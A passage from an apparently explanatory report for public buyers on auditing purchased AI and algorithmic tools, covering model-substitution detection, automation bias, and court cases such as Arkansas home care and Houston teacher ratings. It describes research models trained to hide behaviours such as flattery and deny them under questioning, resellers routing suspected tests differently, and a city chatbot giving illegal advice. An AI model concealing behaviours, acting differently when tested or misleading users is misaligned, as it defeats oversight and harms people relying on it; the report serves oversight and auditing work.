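The group's 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the lowest temperature, a model usually starts its reply to a given input with the same word every time. For a few inputs, two words are tied as the most likely first word, and the reply switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two words disappears. Chauvin and colleagues found such inputs by trial and error, then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight changed and did not change back. One of these changes matched a hosting company's public log, which recorded the replacement of a model from the French developer Mistral with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

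These two methods compare a service with its own past. A buyer may also want to know whether it is getting the model it paid for, since a reseller can save money by supplying a cheaper one. To check this, the buyer needs a trusted reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the service with a genuine copy that the auditor runs, which is possible only when the developer has released the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own service as the reference. The auditor asks both services to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own pattern of choices. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents.

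Methods for detecting model substitution caught most substitutions in researchers' tests. *KBF (2026)* reports a test that uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of 16 genuine services. Substitution is harder to detect when a provider swaps the model in only some replies. *API-TAIL (2026)* tests for swaps in one reply out of ten. Its test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 genuine services.

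None of these studies tested a finished product that a council would buy. A housing summariser adds its own system prompt and may search the council's documents, so it will differ from the bare model even when the vendor is honest. *AgentProv (2026)* reports that providers' system prompts caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution, and Miao and colleagues found that small configuration changes could have the same effect. Comparing the tool with its own earlier behaviour avoids this problem, because the council wants to detect unannounced changes to the system prompt.

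To adapt these methods, the council would need a test account, permission to send repeated automated requests, and a fixed set of documents for the tool to search. Without fixed documents, an update to the council's own housing policy would look like a change of model. A weekly test with a 5% threshold raises two or three false alarms a year by chance, so the council should respond only to changes that persist. Chauvin and colleagues required a shift to last at least four days.

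An alarm does not show what changed, or whether the tool got worse. The sensible response is to rerun the paired tests and the marked questions, which measure things the council cares about. A contract can also require the vendor to give notice of changes, but the vendor cannot report changes that its own supplier has not disclosed to it.

### What outside testing can miss

All these methods rely on a tool's answers, and a tool can have a fault that its answers rarely reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an investigator finds such a fault. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and taught them not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess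 was correct in 35.5% of its attempts. The best technique that needed no access to the model's inner workings raised this to 58%. Techniques that used such access did less well, so greater access did not automatically help.

The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary answers. It had more trouble with behaviour that emerges over a longer exchange, and using chat alone it identified undue deference to the user in only 17 of 64 attempts. A question set of only single requests would have the same weakness. For a chatbot that advises tenants, council officers should include conversations in which a tenant insists on a rule that does not exist, and record whether the tool gives in.

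These percentages do not estimate the risk in a purchased tool, because the researchers planted the behaviours and trained the models to conceal them, which few vendors have any reason to do. A stronger investigator might also have found more. The experiment does show that a tool's output about its own behaviour is poor evidence, and that a clean test result covers only the situations the testers tried.

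A dishonest supplier could also recognise a test and treat it differently. Miao and colleagues warn that a reseller can inspect incoming requests and send the suspicious ones to the genuine model. Fifty identical questions about colours are easy to spot. The council can make its tests harder to recognise by basing the marked questions on real files and having officers submit them from their usual accounts over several weeks.

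Outputs are also weak evidence of what the vendor wants from the tool. Suppose the vendor of the tenants' chatbot also sells debt advice and has set the chatbot to mention it whenever money comes up. Officers who mark answers for accuracy would pass them all, because the service exists and the details are correct. They would notice the pattern only if their marking standard covered who benefits from each recommendation, or if the vendor had disclosed the arrangement in writing.

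## What professional knowledge catches and what it misses

Between tests, a buyer relies on its own staff to notice when a tool goes wrong. Public bodies often defend their tools by saying that a trained person makes the final decision and will stop a bad output from doing harm. That defence combines four claims: staff know things about a case that the tool does not; they can tell a wrong output from a merely surprising one; they have the time and authority to depart from the tool's output; and somebody acts on the faults they report.

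Critics of the defence point to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook what it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. An officer using the council's tenancy tool might visit a household because it scored 90, even though the file shows the tenant cleared the debt last week. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The officer might also make an error of omission by ignoring a worried call from a tenant's sister because the household scored 12.

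### What staff know that the tool does not

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When a teacher or relative reports a concern, a call worker gathers information and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, both have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version used county records to predict whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw the highest score of any child in the report. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

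University researchers developed the tool with the county, so it is not a typical purchase, and the county has been unusually open about it. Buyers of private tools may get less cooperation. Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped their tools after brief trials because of high error rates and opacity, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

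Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where the records held something else. Staff had therefore seen some wrong scores, most of them only slightly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to find out whether staff had followed the wrong scores. They compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 reports.

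Staff often made the right decision despite a wrong score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators opened cases for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, so staff seem to have chosen well. Staff were less consistent in overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the families the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

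De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff could do this because they still heard the calls and could open the county's records, which held the correct information. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

The fault was a bug, however, and the correct score still predicted repeat reports and foster care. The study therefore shows that staff can compensate for a miscalculated score, but not that they can detect a wrong target. Compensating for the wrong scores also did not lead staff to the bug. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found it if the screen had shown the inputs, although staff might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

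Allegheny's staff also offset a difference in how the tool scored Black and white children. After Cheng and colleagues published their analysis, the county sent them better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures. The table gives the share of children whose cases went to an investigator. The middle row shows a simulation in which the county investigates every family with a score of 15 or more.

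| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone, simulated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff using the tool kept the gap close to what it had been before. A gap is not necessarily an error, since children in one group may face more danger than children in another. Accuracy is harder to compare. The first analysis found the tool more accurate than staff (51.0% to 46.5%), but the corrected one found staff slightly more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Both analyses also measured staff accuracy by how well staff predicted repeat reports and foster care, which they were not trying to predict.

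For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the same office to see how they made decisions. The workers knew, for instance, that parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score without any new danger to the child. In one case, a father's record seemed to have raised a family's score, but the call worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because a caller described a visiting relative who was not in the tool's data.

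A randomised trial in another US county suggests that this kind of knowledge can help children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar score, which predicts removal into foster care within two years, on a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate, and could look up the score for a random selection of families. They did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the overall rate of investigation was the same in both groups.

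Teams with the tool did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the improvement did not come from obeying the score. The teams' written notes suggest that the score turned their attention to matters it did not cover, such as how a family's circumstances had changed. In the researchers' simulations, following the score automatically would probably have done worse.

The trial shows that a score with a debatable target can be useful to people who treat it as one piece of information. It did not test whether these teams would notice a fault, because nobody gave them wrong scores. The tool's developer also leads the research programme that includes the trial, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

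### Telling a wrong output from a surprising one

Results from other settings are much less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues quote Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, who wrote that most research suggests "people are unable to provide reliable oversight of algorithms". They present Allegheny as a contrasting case and warn against generalising from either.

Some of the contrary evidence concerns trained officials. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges set aside low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This widened the racial gap in who went to jail. In Maryland, where human errors had led to some wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

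Allegheny's staff showed roughly the reverse pattern, catching scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. This may be because people check hardest for the mistake they most fear making, which at a child abuse hotline is leaving a child in danger. If so, a buyer should expect its staff to catch errors well in only one direction, and use its tests to look for errors in the other.

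*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians with some university education who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could switch.

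In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. A statistical model limited to wrong advice predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets and the public failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, though some of these people may have been confident in their first answer.

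Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but their design cannot establish this. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in May 2025. Cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

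The result applies only partly to a housing office or a hospital ward. The cadets were students doing one simple task, and in the easier rounds they could answer from the picture alone, but a benefits officer who doubts a fraud score has no such picture to check. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter a lot with tools that raise no alert in most cases.

Cadets in the experiment switched in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Chance determined whether the advice was right, so the description gave no information about its accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust. Staff may respond similarly when a vendor calls a tool "validated", so a buyer should give them its own test results instead.

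**Feedback.** To learn which surprising scores are wrong, staff need to find out what happened afterwards. A nurse usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis. A call worker who decides against an investigation may hear nothing more unless somebody reports the family again. Grimon and Mills calculated from California's records for 2014 to 2019 that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Staff without feedback can make such mistakes for years and remain confident in their judgement. The council could reduce this problem by sending each officer a short monthly list of the households they decided not to visit and what happened to them.

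A tool that is nearly always right can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A buyer therefore cannot assume that staff who caught errors in the first month will still catch them in the third year.

Another study of child abuse hotline decisions, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the tool's scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This does not show that the newer workers were wrong. But if an office's independent judgement comes from people who learned the job without the tool, that judgement will shrink as they leave. Only four of the nine call workers Kawakami and colleagues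 interviewed were sure they had done the job without the tool. An office could preserve that judgement by having new staff decide some cases before they see the score.

Staff who do not know what a score predicts can hardly judge whether it is wrong. Most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues studied knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of daily use. The county had given them minimal information because it feared they might alter the inputs to get the score they wanted.

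The workers tried to work out how the tool behaved by betting on what a score would be, and some ran it with and without a relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but they believed that listing more people always raised the score, when in fact a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and could not tell whether this was a fault. The county's fear of manipulation was reasonable, but that risk comes mainly from disclosing the weight of each input. Telling staff what outcome the score predicts, and over what period, gives them much less scope for manipulation and lets them recognise when that outcome is not relevant.

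### Time and authority to disagree

Staff with formal authority to override a tool can still feel pressure to follow it. In Allegheny, supervisors who overrode a mandatory investigation had to write an explanation. The designers meant this to prompt reflection, but staff found it tedious. An analytics team also held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Workers knew of no official limit, but several believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some admitted to following the score against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one said.

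The pressure also caused problems elsewhere in the service. Investigators complained to one supervisor about some of the resulting cases, and the supervisor found it hard to justify those cases because investigators did not see the score. A buyer that measures only how often staff follow a tool may therefore be measuring their obedience to pressure.

Workload can have the same effect without any pressure from managers. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on automated advice. The council can estimate its own risk from its officers' hours and the number of households flagged. If an officer needs 40 minutes to check a file properly and has ten hours a week for it, she can check 15 households. If the tool flags 45, she will have to follow the score or skim the file for the other 30. The remedy is to raise the threshold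 or hire more officers, since more training would not give her the time.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools. Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The oversight duties, like those on documentation, will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

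Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but doubt that it assigns responsibility to the right party. Only providers have a duty to enable awareness of automation bias. But the bias occurs among staff of the organisation using the tool, and its causes include workload, motivation and management as well as design. In Allegheny, changing the software would not have altered what staff thought the monthly meetings were for.

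They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a tool, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and for many public decisions nobody does. They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias. A public buyer does not need to wait for this, because it already controls overseers' workload and training, and the consequences they face for disagreeing with the tool.

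### What a pattern of overrides can reveal

Allegheny's staff could report suspect scores, but some had given up doing so. One supervisor said nobody usually acknowledged the comments, and other staff found the replies they received unhelpful or dismissive. A worker whose replies had only explained why the score was right said the arrangement did not feel like "a two-way street". However, the county had acted on some earlier requests. In 2018, for example, it added the type of allegation to the tool's inputs because workers wanted the score to reflect it.

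Individual complaints are easy to dismiss because a single override proves little. Suppose a housing officer decides not to visit a tenant with a score of 85 because she knows that a benefit payment will clear the debt on Friday. She is right, and the tenant keeps the home. But about three in four households the tool flags keep their homes anyway, so even a tool with a sound target would produce many overrides like this one.

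A year of overrides is more informative. In this invented example, an override means skipping a household the tool flagged or visiting one it did not. The council has sorted 2,000 households by how much rent they owed.

| | Households | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, owing more than £2,000 | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Flagged, owing less | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Not flagged, owing more than £2,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
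| Not flagged, owing less | 1,660 | 83 | 5% |

The overall override rate is 8%, which probably wouldn't cause concern. But most of the alerts officers rejected were about large debts, and nearly all the extra households they visited had small ones. If the tool had the right target and made scattered mistakes, overrides should depend much less on the size of the debt. This suggests that the tool predicts debt and the officers are looking for something else.

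It could also mean that the officers are wrong, for example because they dislike visiting tenants with large arrears. To find out, the council checks what happened to the households. Of the 64 with large debts that officers left out, 3 (5%) lost their homes within six months. Of the 83 with small debts that officers visited unprompted, 25 (30%) had already received an eviction notice by the time the officer arrived. The council now has evidence that the tool has the wrong target, which it can take to the vendor. If 20 of the 64 had lost their homes, the same table would have been evidence against the officers.

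For this analysis, the council needs a log of the score, the officer's decision, a reason from a short list and the eventual outcome. It also needs officers who feel free to disagree with the tool. In a study by Kawakami and colleagues, some workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they no longer expected their feedback to change it. A falling override rate can therefore mean that the tool has improved or that staff have given up on correcting it, and setting a target for the rate would make it impossible to tell which.

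Overrides also reveal only the faults that staff can see. If tenants who speak little English rarely call the council, officers have no reason to question their low scores, and nothing unusual will appear in the log. To find such cases, somebody has to check a random sample of households that neither the tool nor the officers picked out.

### When a tool writes the notes

Where nobody has logged overrides, old case notes can serve a similar purpose. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compares scores from a risk assessment form, adopted by more than 30 US states, with the notes of the caseworkers who filled it in. The scores differed significantly from the notes because they did not reflect what the caseworkers had written about risk in the family. A buyer can make the same comparison with a few dozen of its own files.

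This check works only if the notes contain the caseworker's own observations. AI notetakers, which some social workers now use to record visits and draft notes, can weaken it. The person who made the visit can compare the draft with what they remember, at least for a day or two, but a supervisor, a court or the next social worker has only the note. If the draft leaves out a child's remark and nobody restores it, neither a scoring tool that uses the file nor the person who is supposed to catch that tool's mistakes will have it.

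Tests of related tools give some reason for concern. Ontario's evaluators found both invented details and omissions in the notes that AI tools drafted for doctors. Invented details are probably easier to catch, because they contradict what the professional remembers, while noticing an omission requires recalling the missing fact unprompted. Small, consistent omissions, like the gender difference Rickman found in summaries of care records, are even harder to catch because they do not show in individual cases.

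Social workers' corrections to the drafts are a kind of override, so the buyer should keep both the draft and the signed version. If staff keep adding what the child said, the notetaker is consistently leaving it out, and the buyer can report the fault. If nobody edits the notes, the drafts may be good or staff may not be reading them. One way to find out is to ask staff to write down the main facts of a visit before they open the draft, in perhaps one case in twenty, and compare the two.

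### Asking professionals before the purchase

Professionals can question a tool's target before they have any outputs to override. In Allegheny, five call workers and two supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that a repeat report does not necessarily mean a child is in danger. The second report may concern something different or come from a hostile former partner. The tool's designers also found problems with using repeat reports as a target and removed it in 2018, two years after the launch. Call workers could have raised the objection before anyone built the tool.

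Researchers seem to have given child welfare agencies little help with this. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had consulted child welfare workers about their concerns and needs. Yet *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

Professionals' objections are not always evidence of misalignment, though. Several Allegheny workers also rejected foster care placement as the prediction target, because their job was to judge whether a child was safe now, not what might happen within two years. One added that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, since only the county can remove a child. But Grimon and Mills note that foster care placement is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records, and the designers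 had wanted the tool to make staff consider longer-term risk. Part of this dispute is therefore a policy question that the county's leaders have to settle. An early meeting with staff would have revealed the disagreement before the designers built one side's answer into the score.

For the tenancy tool, the council could ask a few housing officers which decision the score should inform, how much warning they need and which tenants the records tend to miss. Their answers should define the outcome in both the tender and the local validation, as doctors' definitions did in the better sepsis tests.

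Buyers can also use the tender to make sure staff are able to override a tool. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that if the buyer does not specify how staff will interact with a tool, the vendor will decide. The tool may then have an override button that staff cannot use under time pressure. They propose requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. They would also have representative users test these features before the buyer accepts the tool. They have not tried these proposals in a real purchase, but the council's analysis of overrides would need the logs they describe.

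The acceptance test could measure the officers as well as the software. The council could take 40 closed cases, give ten of them a badly wrong score, and ask officers to decide all 40 with the full files and at their normal speed. If they catch eight of the ten with half an hour per case but only three with five minutes, the council has learned how many alerts its staff can supervise. People may behave differently when no real family is at stake, so the result is only a rough guide, but it would still be more informative than an assurance that a trained person makes the final decision.

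## When complaints, auditors and courts find the problem first

When testing and staff oversight both fail, someone outside the buying team may be the first to notice a fault. A woman who loses half her care hours knows it the same day, and a lawyer or union that hears from dozens of people like her can compare their cases. If the buyer or vendor refuses to explain, a court can order them to release records. Famous cases show what the buyer could have checked, but they probably exaggerate how often outsiders get there first, because a buyer that quietly fixes a fault rarely makes the news.

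### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as bathing and dressing, so that they can stay in their own homes. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of care each person needed. From January 2016, an assessor entered answers to a questionnaire, and an algorithm used them to place the person in a category with a set number of hours. Officials argued that nurses' decisions had left room for favouritism. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved the revised programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

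About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by their lawyer. The state said many others gained hours. People whose condition had not changed discussed their cases with each other and could not understand why they had lost care. Some went to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which provides free lawyers. Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016.

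The errors came to light during the case, when Brant Fries, whose research group had designed the algorithm, worked out the category of one plaintiff, 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs, from her assessment. The state's lawyer then admitted that the state had used the wrong calculation. The vendor that installed the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). The vendor accepted that it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. For diabetes, it had used a version of the algorithm that left the condition out, as New York also did. Fries estimated that this had harmed about 19% of beneficiaries, but he called the choice marginal rather than an error.

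Nobody at the agency had noticed either problem. Assessors told people that the computer had made the decision, and the agency had no routine for checking the computer. The agency could have done what Fries did and had someone who knew the designer's rules work out the categories for 50 assessments by hand. The diabetes omission affected nearly one beneficiary in five, so a random sample of that size would almost certainly have included several of those people.

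The cerebral palsy error was a bug that became misalignment because nobody corrected it. Some of the lost hours resulted from state policy instead. The algorithm sorted people into categories by need, but the state decided how many hours each category received, so people who thought every category got too few were objecting to the state's decision.

The courts ruled on the state's procedures without deciding whether the algorithm measured need correctly. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that the federal judge found the state had given inadequate notice of the change. In May 2018, a state judge barred the algorithm until the agency adopted it through a proper public process. In an earlier appeal in that case, the state's Supreme Court held that beneficiaries could sue without first going through the agency's own appeals, according to Justia's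 *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

The agency still did not heed complaints after losing in court. Its replacement system, introduced in 2019, found about 30% of existing beneficiaries ineligible for any care. Their lawyer says in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that his team warned the state more than 20 times that people had a right to appeal before a cut took effect. In 2023, the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

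Missouri was more open. It published its proposed care algorithm in late 2018, which let outsiders examine it, according to Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology*. The National Health Law Program reports that legal aid groups sued in Nebraska in May 2026 over an algorithm that they say cuts home care for many people.

### Teacher ratings in Houston

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to rate its teachers from 2011 to 2015. The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A ratio of −1 to 1 meant no detectable difference from the average, and a ratio below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. For example, a teacher whose students fell 3 points short would have a ratio of −1.9 if the standard error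 were 1.6, but −2.1 if it were 1.4. A small mistake in the data could therefore change a teacher's band.

A teacher's score band could decide whether they kept their job. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a district goal of keeping no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. Student results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district also judged principals on whether it was removing enough of these teachers, which gave them a reason not to question a low score.

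The district acted on the scores even though SAS kept its method for calculating them secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor hired anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce their own. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher. The district also acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but would not promptly correct a score after finding one.

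Houston teachers had experienced the effects of the EVAAS scoring system for years before the court described them. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins studied those effects in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* (2012), two years before the teachers' union and several teachers sued. The teachers argued that the scores were inaccurate and that the tests did not match what they taught, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*.

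In May 2017, the court rejected some of the teachers' claims but let them pursue the claim that they had no fair chance to challenge their scores. The judge distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly and whether the score measured good teaching, and found that teachers had no meaningful way to check the calculation. The case therefore shows that the district could not have known whether the scores were wrong or misaligned, but it does not show that they were.

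The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In the settlement, it agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they cannot independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. A buyer could adopt the same rule before any lawsuit. If the vendor will not let anyone recalculate a score, the buyer could use it to decide whom to help or what to review more closely, but not to take away a job or a benefit.

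### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, the journalist Colin Lecher reported that the chatbot was telling landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

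Anyone could type a question into the chatbot, so Lecher could test it without a court order or the vendor's cooperation. The city knew that the answers might be wrong, since the page carried a warning, but shopkeepers had to work out for themselves which ones were. The city's own housing and employment lawyers would probably have found the problem before the launch by asking a few dozen questions. After the report, the city kept the chatbot online and added to its warnings. In January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

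### An audit that the buyer allowed

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and choose a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings recorded between September 2017 and September 2022. The audit covered seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision.

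The main measure was the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Overall, the results looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell separated the shortlists by type of job:

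| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The records contained no candidates aged 55 and over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, or somebody may have removed them from the data. Complaints would probably not reveal this gap, because people who never enter a system have no decision to complain about. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the records with the official labour force survey, which any public employment service could do.

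The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would narrow any gap measured in points. On those rough figures, the ratio of women's rate to men's also rose, from about 0.7 to almost 0.9, so women's relative position seems to have improved. The paper does not establish why.

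The audit was possible because the agency handed over five years of operational records and cooperated throughout. A university researcher arranged the collaboration, and an EU research project paid for it. But neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. The agency also kept no record of which search terms analysts used, whether they filtered by age or sex (which the platform allows), or which candidates a search left out.

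As a result, the audit could not determine whether the gaps came from the platform, the analysts or the candidates. It also lacked data on qualifications and experience, which might explain some of the difference. Its finding on candidates from outside the EU is weaker, because it reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates reached an employer, which would be less than one person. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, sells algorithm audits, so it has an interest in the paper's recommendation of continuous monitoring, although the changes between 2017 and 2022 do support that recommendation.

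### What public registers show

Outsiders can investigate a tool only if they know it exists. Some governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. The register lists each system's name, purpose, users, stage of development and, usually, who built it. Vendors built 38% of the systems, including 46 built by Microsoft. Other buyers could search the register for public bodies that use the same product and ask them how it performs.

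The entries contain much less about how staff use the tools. One border tool, which flags high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the results. About a quarter of entries do not specify what data the system uses. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. It does not name Chinook, which immigration officials are known to use on visa applications, though the tool may be listed under another name. Das and colleagues studied the wording of the register, not the systems, so the systems may have safeguards that their entries omit.

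De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested a register by asking eight people from a Dutch municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups to use its entry for Avola, a contractor's tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The entry recorded that the municipality had assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it found.

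The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which contained no evidence of violations and no error rate. Where the form asked for an error rate, somebody had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, so the researchers suspect that nobody combines them to look for patterns. The study is small and covers one tool, and the vendor may have its own tests. Even so, an outsider relying on the register would have known that an assessment existed and probably assumed that somebody had measured the errors.

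De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found registers also have a "disciplinary effect", because officials who fill in an entry have to find out what they are running and what its risks are. A buyer can strengthen this effect by publishing the error rate and the date of the last test, or by writing "not measured" where there is no figure, since that admission would be embarrassing enough to prompt a test.

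### Reading complaints and appeals as data

A buyer already receives the complaints, so it can compare cases without waiting for a lawyer to do it. It needs to record the tool and version, what the person says is wrong and what the review found, then count the complaints every month. A cluster that begins just after a launch or an update deserves an investigation, even if each complaint has a plausible answer. In Arkansas, a good first step would have been to list people whose care hours had fallen although their health had not improved.

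The share of appeals that succeed is a useful warning sign, but it probably overstates how often the tool is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose a council's tool cuts home-care hours for 2,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 40 win. Applying that 40% rate to all the cuts would give 800 mistakes. To get a better estimate, the council can pick 100 of the other 1,900 people at random and have a nurse reassess them without seeing the tool's answer. If 15 of those cuts turn out to be wrong, the council should expect about 285 mistakes among the 1,900, in addition to the 40 it knows about. With a sample of that size, the true number among the 1,900 could be anywhere from about 165 to 445.

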